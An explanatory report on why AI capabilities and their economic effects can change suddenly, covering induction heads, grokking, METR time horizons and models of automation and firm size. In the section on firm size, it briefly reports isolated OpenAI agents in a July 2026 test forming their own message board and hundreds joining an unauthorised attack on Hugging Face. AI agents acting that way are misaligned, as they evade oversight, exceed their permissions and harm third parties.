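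Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form within a short period of training, during which models become much better at using earlier parts of a text. The period did not coincide with any planned change in the training settings, and it appeared again when the researchers trained some of the small models on different text. The change also made the models wrong more often when a word that had appeared before was followed by something new.

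In the small models studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. One likely reason for the suddenness is that the mechanism has two main parts, and neither is much use for this without the other. The first marks each word with the word before it, and the second uses those marks to find a match. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, calculate that in a simplified model the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long.

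Another sudden change is "grokking", which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained a small network on part of a table of sums in an unusual kind of arithmetic. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 updates, but showed little sign of solving new ones until about 100,000 and needed close to a million to solve nearly all of the new ones.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed how a network of this kind worked. They found that the parts that calculated the answer, rather than recalling it, had been growing gradually for a long time before the score on new examples rose. The score jumped as further training removed the answers the network had memorised. The researchers could find a smooth measure of progress only after they understood the network's method.

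Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds in the loss instead of the number of parameters. They rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and only then improved. This is good evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain sudden abilities, though performance that starts to improve at a threshold may still improve gradually.

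Many of the abilities on Wei's list might also have a common source. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute these abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to follow examples in the prompt.

### Differences between training runs

Developers fill a model with random numbers before training starts. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained many models of each size on addition, changing only the random choices, and then tested them on longer numbers. At many sizes, most models did either well or badly, with few in between.

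Suppose a successful training run produces a model that scores 90 per cent, and a failed run produces one that scores zero. If 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes, the average score rises fairly smoothly from 9 to 27, 54 and 81 per cent. But someone who trains one model of each size will see a jump from zero to 90 per cent. The jump is real for that series of models, but the size at which it appears is partly luck. Developers rarely train their largest models more than once, so they usually can't tell whether the jump would appear at the same size again.

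*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found something similar within individual training runs. The study used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten sets of random starting values for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tries to predict when an ability will appear in each training run. It uses an early sign that an induction head will form, and tests for false alarms on runs in which the researchers had made the ability impossible to learn. The sign gave no false alarms in ten such runs on simple artificial languages, but ten out of ten in a language where models had another reason to develop it. A stricter combination of signs gave no false alarms in either case and put the runs in exactly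 the right order.

That is impressive for an ability whose mechanism researchers already understand, but it is not much help with an ability nobody has thought of. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests finding the loss at which broad abilities such as planning appear, so developers can prepare, but this remains a proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

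### From steps to time horizons

On a long piece of work, scoring is often all-or-nothing for practical reasons. A program with one serious mistake may not run at all. It is then useful to turn the formula round and ask how long a task a model can finish at a chosen success rate, s. If H is the number of steps, then pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln p = ln s, so:

H = ln s / ln p

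| Step reliability (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point to its score on a short test, but makes the tasks it can complete ten times as long. When the error rate is small, halving it doubles H. If a developer keeps halving the error rate at regular intervals, accuracy will rise by smaller and smaller amounts while the length of tasks grows exponentially.

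When a model's error rate per step halves, its success rate on a whole task rises to roughly the square root of what it was. A model that finishes 3 per cent of its attempts at some task will finish about 17 per cent after one halving, then 42, 65 and 80 per cent. If errors halve every seven months, the rise from 3 to 80 per cent takes a little over two years, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. That is faster than the adoption of tractors, but slow enough for people to notice the change as it happens.

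### Adding up words

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow a long series of simple steps. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

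Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the model had trouble with long texts or because its earlier mistakes caused new ones. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they replaced every previous answer with the correct one, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. When they put in more wrong answers, accuracy fell further, an effect they call "self-conditioning". A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a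 record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

Larger models did much better on longer tasks but still made more mistakes when the record included their earlier ones. "Thinking" models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the record also helped. Telling an ordinary model to check its work didn't fully solve the problem.

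In the last experiment, the researchers gave each model all the words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. No model that answered directly managed more than six words.

| Thinking model | Longest list | Step reliability this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
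| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column comes from the formula, assuming that every step is equally reliable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ in reliability by less than 0.2 percentage points per step, but GPT-5's list is 18 times as long. These models are from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The task is simple enough for a short computer program to do perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues point out that doing well at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

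### A half-life for AI agents

Few real tasks come with a count of their steps, so the research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave 170 tasks, mostly in software, to people and to AI agents, which are models that can use a computer. They then estimated each model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve of its success rate against human time. The time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

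The best model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 15. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element, and its 50 per cent horizon is its half-life, h:

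chance of finishing a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task, but only a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. The formula predicts that an 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50 per cent one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 0.25 times as long, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across all the models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were between one-sixth and one-quarter as long as the 50 per cent ones, which fits the formula slightly less well.

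Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If the half-life is an hour, the formula gives 19 minutes at 80 per cent, 52 seconds at 99 per cent and five seconds at 99.9 per cent. Ord estimated that, at the seven-month doubling time, the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon.

People did not fit the formula. They completed about 50 per cent of tasks that took an hour and a half, so by the formula they should have completed only about 0.4 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. Ord thought this might be because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

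In February 2026 he gave up the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that adds one number, c, to the formula:

chance of finishing a task of length t = 2^(−(t/h)^c)

If c is 1, the failure rate is constant as before, and if c is below 1, the rate seems to fall as the task goes on. The analysis estimated c at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table shows what this means for agents and people with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour.

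| Length of task | Constant failure rate (c = 1) | AI model (c = 0.6) | Person (c = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

On this curve, success falls off more slowly on long tasks but is lower on short ones. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99 per cent reliability, although much useful work needs that level.

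### Hard tasks or bad luck?

A failure rate that seems to fall as tasks get longer may in fact be constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1 per cent chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. The average success rate on one-minute tasks is 94.5 per cent. If every task had the same 5.5 per cent chance of failure per minute, an agent would complete only 3 per cent of hour-long tasks. It actually completes 27 per cent, because it still succeeds on more than half of the easy ones.

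*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a November preprint, proves that METR's curves can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Ord had mentioned this problem in a footnote in 2025. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If an agent's failures were pure bad luck, it would often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In 83 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the attempts either all succeed or all fail, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts were independent.

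An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of an hour therefore tends to succeed reliably at some one-hour tasks and fail reliably at others, rather than having an even chance at each. This makes it more useful than you would expect from its success rate, if its owner can tell which tasks it can do.

Zhao used the repeated attempts to test whether failure rates fall within tasks, and found no evidence that they do. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the rates seem to rise, but in the newer data, whether they rise depends on how METR obtained the human times. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Zhao, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics, says that settling the question will require experiments that use the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues' running total is a simple experiment of this kind, and its failure rate rose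 for models without thinking.

### The limits of METR's measurements

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI models as those taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model that improves at a constant rate will therefore move quickly through the range from two to 30 minutes, where its time horizon may grow tenfold with only a small gain in ability. A tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain.

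The human times are uncertain too. METR typically had about four attempts per task, and for 29 per cent of the tasks it used a value from an expert because it had too few valid times. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent when these times are treated differently. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

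METR has also been running out of hard tasks. In January 2026, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements beyond 16 hours were unreliable.

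Its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), appeared on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

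METR's trend may not hold for work inside companies. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the tasks models can complete in OpenAI's actual research are much shorter than the trend implies, and that the length they can complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Real work is messier than tests that a computer can mark, but employees may also give better models harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is.

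### A 32-step exercise

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In its 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and finished three of its ten attempts. The average number of steps rose by less than 40 per cent, while the share of attempts that reached the end rose from zero to 30 per cent. Nobody defended the simulated network, so the models might do worse against a real one.

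The formula pⁿ predicts the direction of the change correctly but overestimates how often both models finish. If every step were equally reliable and the first failure ended the attempt, a model averaging 16 steps would be about 95 per cent reliable per step and would finish 22 per cent of its attempts. A model averaging 22 steps would finish about 46 per cent. There were too few attempts to be sure, but lower completion rates are what one would expect if some of the later steps are much harder than the rest.

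Improvement on one hard step can produce a jump by itself. Suppose a model is 99.9 per cent reliable at 31 steps of a 32-step task and 30 per cent reliable at the other, so that it finishes 29 per cent of its attempts. Making the 31 easy steps perfect would raise this only to 30 per cent, but raising the hard step to 90 per cent would bring it to 87 per cent. The average reliability of the 32 steps would rise only from 97.7 to 99.6 per cent, so someone who watched only the average could easily miss the cause.

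Steps can also fail together. Suppose a model misunderstands one task in ten and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Its average step reliability is 90 per cent, and it finishes 90 per cent of 32-step tasks. If the steps failed independently, it would finish only 3 per cent.

### Correcting mistakes

The formula also assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, but people fix most of their mistakes. If a model makes an error in 1 per cent of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave an unrepaired error. Its 50 per cent horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

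Checking the work partway through has a similar effect. An agent with 99 per cent step reliability finishes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. If it can check its work perfectly after every ten steps and redo a failed block once, it finishes 91 per cent of the time.

Models seem to have become better at adapting to their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read records of failed attempts and found that a newer model did this far more often than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat its mistakes. Both models still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

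But repairs work only if something reveals the mistake while it can still be undone. A programmer can rerun code but can't take back an email that a customer has read. A model that checks its own answer may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

This may partly explain the weaker results in METR's November update. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can quickly find out whether their code runs by running it, but no similar check exists for whether a test is worth building or an argument is good.

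## How firms change as AI improves

If a model writes good code but can't judge which program is worth building, a person still has to decide. Most businesses likewise combine tasks, and what they sell depends on all of them. AI may therefore improve for years while changing a firm very little, until it is good enough for the firm to reorganize the rest of its work around it.

### When one bad task spoils the product

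The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components. It exploded in 1986 because cold weather on launch day made one kind of component fail: the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. Michael Kremer, the economist behind the model of population and ideas, named a theory of production after them. In Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the value of a product depends on every task that goes into it:

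value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here q₁ is the share of the value that survives the first task, q₂ the share that survives the second, and so on. A worker with a q of 0.95 might ruin one product in twenty, or take 5 per cent off the value of each. The equation is the same as pⁿ for language models, except that p can differ at each step. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example that nobody wants a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

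Because the qualities multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others are done well. Suppose a product needs ten tasks and a machine raises the quality of one from 0.5 to 0.9. The machine adds about 15 per cent of the product's full value if workers do each of the other nine at 0.9, and about 37 per cent if they do them at 0.99.

Kremer used the model to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. In the early twentieth century, a cotton worker in New England did as much work as nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China with the same equipment. In the model, small differences in skill can produce large gaps like this. If production takes ten tasks and a third of income goes to the owners of machinery, a country whose workers are all 1 per cent more skilled has wages about 16 per cent higher.

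This curve is steep but has no jump. A jump can appear when a firm has to choose between doing a task by hand and giving it to a machine.

### What workers do with the time they save

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a limit on the worker's time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

Suppose a product needs three tasks and is worth £1,000 a day if all three are done perfectly. A worker who spends the whole day on one task does it perfectly, but one who spends half the day on it achieves a quality of 0.5, and one who spends a third of the day achieves 0.33. A machine does any one task at a quality of 0.9 and costs £300 a day.

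| Tasks given to machines | Value of a day's output | Value after paying for the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £37 | £37 |
| 1 | £225 | −£75 |
| 2 | £810 | £210 |
| 3 | £729 | −£171 |

In one example, a firm buys no machines until their quality reaches about 0.80, and then buys two at once, because one alone would lose money but two make a profit. Gans and Goldfarb find that automation can come in bundles like this even when the machines improve smoothly.

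The worker keeps the third task, and the whole £810 now depends on it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while machines take over part of their job. When that happens, forecasts that only count how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overestimate how many workers AI displaces.

The American telephone company AT&T shows how long a firm can take to reorganize. Inventors had developed automatic switches by the 1890s, but AT&T began replacing its operators with them only around 1920 and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that one task can hold up automation when many others depend on it, and much of the telephone business depended on the operators. Even after AT&T had adapted, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. It spread as the equipment improved and the markets grew,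 much as the steam engine spread from the coal mines.

### Chains that need only one check

AI also differs from a telephone switch in that someone usually has to check its work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies how this need for checking affects the way firms use AI.

Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: choosing a business question, fetching the data, analysing them, drafting a report and presenting it. She could ask an AI to draft the report from her own analysis, then check the draft. Or she could ask it to fetch the data, analyse them and draft the report, then check only the report herself. They call the second arrangement a chain. It needs one check instead of one for each of the three steps, but it is more likely to fail because the AI has to get all three right.

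If an attempt fails, she tries again. The time she should expect to spend is:

time for a chain = time for one check ÷ chance that every step succeeds

This can make it worth giving AI a step that it does badly. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 25 minutes for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third (the units are arbitrary, and minutes are used here for illustration). AI succeeds at these steps 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives AI only the third, and the work takes 35.4 minutes on average. If AI does all three in a chain, including the second, it succeeds only about one time in four, but each attempt takes just four minutes to request and check, so the work takes 15.6 minutes on average.

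In a simpler example, a job has a hard step, which takes a person 6 minutes, followed by an easy one, which takes 8. Checking the easy step takes 4 minutes. AI of quality α succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. The table shows the fastest arrangement at each level of quality.

| AI quality (α) | Success at the hard step | Fastest arrangement | Minutes of human work |
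|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | Person does both | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.4% | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | 9% | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | 100% | AI does both, with one check | 4.0 |

There are two thresholds, at AI quality levels of 0.50 and about 0.92. At each, the gain from further improvement jumps, but the total time doesn't, because the old and new arrangements take equally long there. Just below the second threshold, raising AI quality by 0.01 saves about three seconds, and just above it the same improvement saves about 75. The work also changes abruptly. Below the second threshold, the worker spends six minutes on the hard step, and above it she only writes requests and checks results.

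The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both with one check and the job takes about 24 minutes.

In the model, checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one, and the worker notices every failure. But in practice, a mistake in fetching the data may be hard to see in a finished report. A firm that worries about this will check more often, so it will need better AI to benefit from long chains.

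### Where one job ends and another begins

Over a longer period, firms can also change who does what. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's hourly wage reflects all the skills her job requires, even those she isn't currently using. In their example, a professor earns a professor's wage while wiping the board.

Suppose lecturing takes an hour and requires skills worth £40 an hour, while wiping the board takes six minutes and requires skills worth £2 an hour. If the professor does both, the university pays £42 an hour for 1.1 hours, or £46.20. If a cleaner wipes the board, it pays £40.20, plus the cost of the professor's time spent finding the cleaner and explaining what to do. If this takes more than nine minutes, it is cheaper for the professor to wipe the board.

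When AI takes over a step inside a chain, the worker no longer needs the skill for that step, so it costs less to give her a wide range of tasks. But the lower skill requirement, along with any help AI gives with handing over work, can also make it cheaper to divide the tasks among several people. The model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

### Tests on real workflows

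Demirer and colleagues tested the chaining part of their model on two datasets. The first was O\*NET, an American database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. For each task, they had an assessment of whether AI could help and data on whether people were using Anthropic's Claude for it. O\*NET doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they used a language model to generate one. The second dataset covered 525 groups of business processes and came with an order that practitioners had written down.

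If chaining AI tasks together reduces checking, we would expect people to use AI for consecutive tasks. They do, but the runs are short, averaging 1.45 tasks in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random.

A task was also more likely to go to AI if AI did the task just before or after it. Each such neighbour raised the probability by about 11 percentage points in a simple comparison, and by 4 to 6 points in stricter comparisons of similar occupations or similar tasks. Tasks two places away made no clear difference in the stricter comparisons.

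The third test was whether firms use less AI when the suitable tasks are scattered through the work. They did in the business processes, but the effect in O\*NET was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest this is because the order of the O\*NET tasks came from a language model. That is possible, but only one of the two collections supports the most important prediction about whole workflows.

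All these results are associations. AI may be good at two neighbouring tasks because both involve writing, whether or not anyone chains them. The tests also cover only a single period, so they don't show whether firms suddenly rearrange their work when AI passes a threshold.

### How large should a firm be?

AI could change the size of firms as well as the work inside them. More people can divide the work more finely, but they also have to explain things to and wait for each other. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two abilities that affect this tradeoff: competence, which is skill at the work itself, and coordination, which is the ability to work with others.

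In their main example, a firm with m workers produces:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

L is the firm's competence and y is its workers' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of working together, which keeps rising with size as long as y is below 1. The firm produces most per worker when its size is:

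m\* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. Doubling competence doubles output per worker in a firm of any size, so the best size stays the same. Changes in coordination do affect the best size.

| Coordination (y) | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
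| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.7 |
| 1 or more | No limit | 5.8 or more |

As y rises from 0.75 to 0.99, the best firm size grows 29-fold but output per worker only doubles. When y is just above 1, a larger firm still has only a slight advantage. At 1.01, a firm that is already large raises its output per worker by about 7 per cent when it grows a thousandfold. In a competitive market with enough customers, however, that advantage can let one giant firm replace all the others.

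AI agents might pass this threshold more easily than people. Copies of one model can give each other their complete working notes, and they don't compete for promotion. But Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and adding agents made planning worse. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

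Agents can also coordinate on work that nobody gave them. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents set up their own message board, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Why a team can beat a cleverer machine

Imas and colleagues' example includes six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers, who score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, which falls sharply if either score is low. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5.

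An AI that scores 4 at both tasks is therefore much more competent than any of these people alone, but less competent than a mixed team of them. Tests that compare one model with one person can miss the team's advantage and undervalue managers. Adding two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination, raises combined output from 165 to 182.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

Imas and colleagues show two ways AI could replace the same people. In their example, a copy of the AI costs 1 to run, and no one will work for less than 1.

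In the first case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its score on both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. People and AI already work in the same firm, which replaces its specialists. Their number falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a person) as the score approaches 3.3.

In the second case, the AI scores 4 at both tasks while its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. At first, all twelve specialists work in firms without AI, where each produces about 13.8 units. A copy of the AI produces about 12.2 units in a firm of the best size, and it matches the specialists' output when its coordination reaches about 0.85. Firms that use only AI then become cheaper, and the number of specialists at work drops from twelve to zero.

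This happens well before coordination reaches 1, so AI can suddenly replace people without first making giant firms possible. The drop is so sharp partly because all the human firms in the example are equally productive. Real firms differ, as the farms that bought reapers did, so they would probably cross the threshold at different times.

The result also depends on the lowest pay people will accept. In a version where they will work for as little as 0.25, specialists keep their jobs even when AI is better than every person at everything. However, their pay falls from 4.15 before AI to 2.90 when AI matches the average person working alone, and to 0.39 when AI is better than everyone at both tasks but no better at coordination.

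These results come from a model, and Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that they are not forecasts. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, also find that firms may replace workers abruptly, but they assume that as ability increases, the cost of AI rises no faster than the cost of people.

### Weak links

Needing every task done can also slow change across a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the tasks machines can't do well will limit the benefits of the tasks they can. They estimate that machines in the United States have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people doing the same kind of task. At that rate, machines' productivity relative to people's doubles about every 23 years. A Markus' Academy summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), reports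 that automation accounts for about half of past economic growth.

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which was about 5.5 for tractors and horses. When it is below 1, doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. The table shows how many times larger total output would become if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost and everything else stayed the same.

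| Share of spending that went on those tasks | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Output if the elasticity is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. By the same arithmetic, raising the share of tasks automated from 90 to 99 per cent would multiply output by ten, the same factor as automating the first 90 per cent. Weak links can therefore delay a large rise in output and then make it steep.

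An earlier paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, points out that links between industries also magnify gains. A typical firm spends about half its revenue on goods from other firms. If every industry becomes 1 per cent more productive, its inputs also become cheaper, and total output rises by about 2 per cent.

The main disagreement is over how soon the remaining tasks will be automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that one version of Jones and Tonetti's paper projected output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, which would double the economy in less than six years. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach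 at least 30 per cent a year by then. Jones and Tonetti call their March version preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

### More code, but few more releases

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete lines of code, those that work alongside the programmer and those that work alone.

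| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at every stage, and commits rise by 180 per cent, six times as much as releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang think the bottleneck is people, who still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. Going by the table above, unlimited help with half of the work would raise output by less than a third at that elasticity.

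Users have benefited even less. The number of new apps grew on most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps did not increase. A larger share of new apps than before had almost no users. These apps may be poor, or people may take a long time to find and adopt good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison could exaggerate the effect of AI tools if people start using them because they are about to begin a busy project. The researchers tried to rule this out by choosing comparison developers who had been equally active beforehand, and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. The comparison could also understate the effect, because one release may now contain more improvements than before. The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

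According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, the benefits of AI depend on whether it also eases the later stages of software development. If it does, firms' releases should begin to catch up with their code.

### Adoption, profits and revenue

AI use is rising gradually among firms across the economy. The share of American firms that reported using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

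In the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. That figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so profits from AI could have grown at firms that already had some.

The revenue of AI developers has risen much faster. Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. By late September 2026 it was near $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). If these figures are right, revenue more than tripled twice, rising steeply rather than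 in a single jump.

AI developers' revenue can rise steeply while their customers report flat profits. A firm pays for AI immediately but may need years to rearrange its work, and competition may force it to pass any savings on to its own customers. In Demirer and colleagues' chaining model, small gains can come just before a threshold. But firms would report the same small gains if AI were never going to help them much, so profit figures can't show whether a threshold is near.

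## When AI research could speed itself up

AI developers use AI to help build new models. A better model may help its developer build the next one sooner, which may then help with the one after. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

### Good's argument and the objection to it

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the underlying assumption that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Suppose instead that each increase is only half as large as the one before. A machine that is 10 points better than its predecessor designs one that is 5 points better still,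 the next gain is 2.5 points, and the gains never add up to more than 20 points.

Gains might shrink like this because researchers find the easiest ideas first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that in industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has needed more and more research. AI developers have also used up some easy improvements that they can make only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

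### Returns on reinvested intelligence

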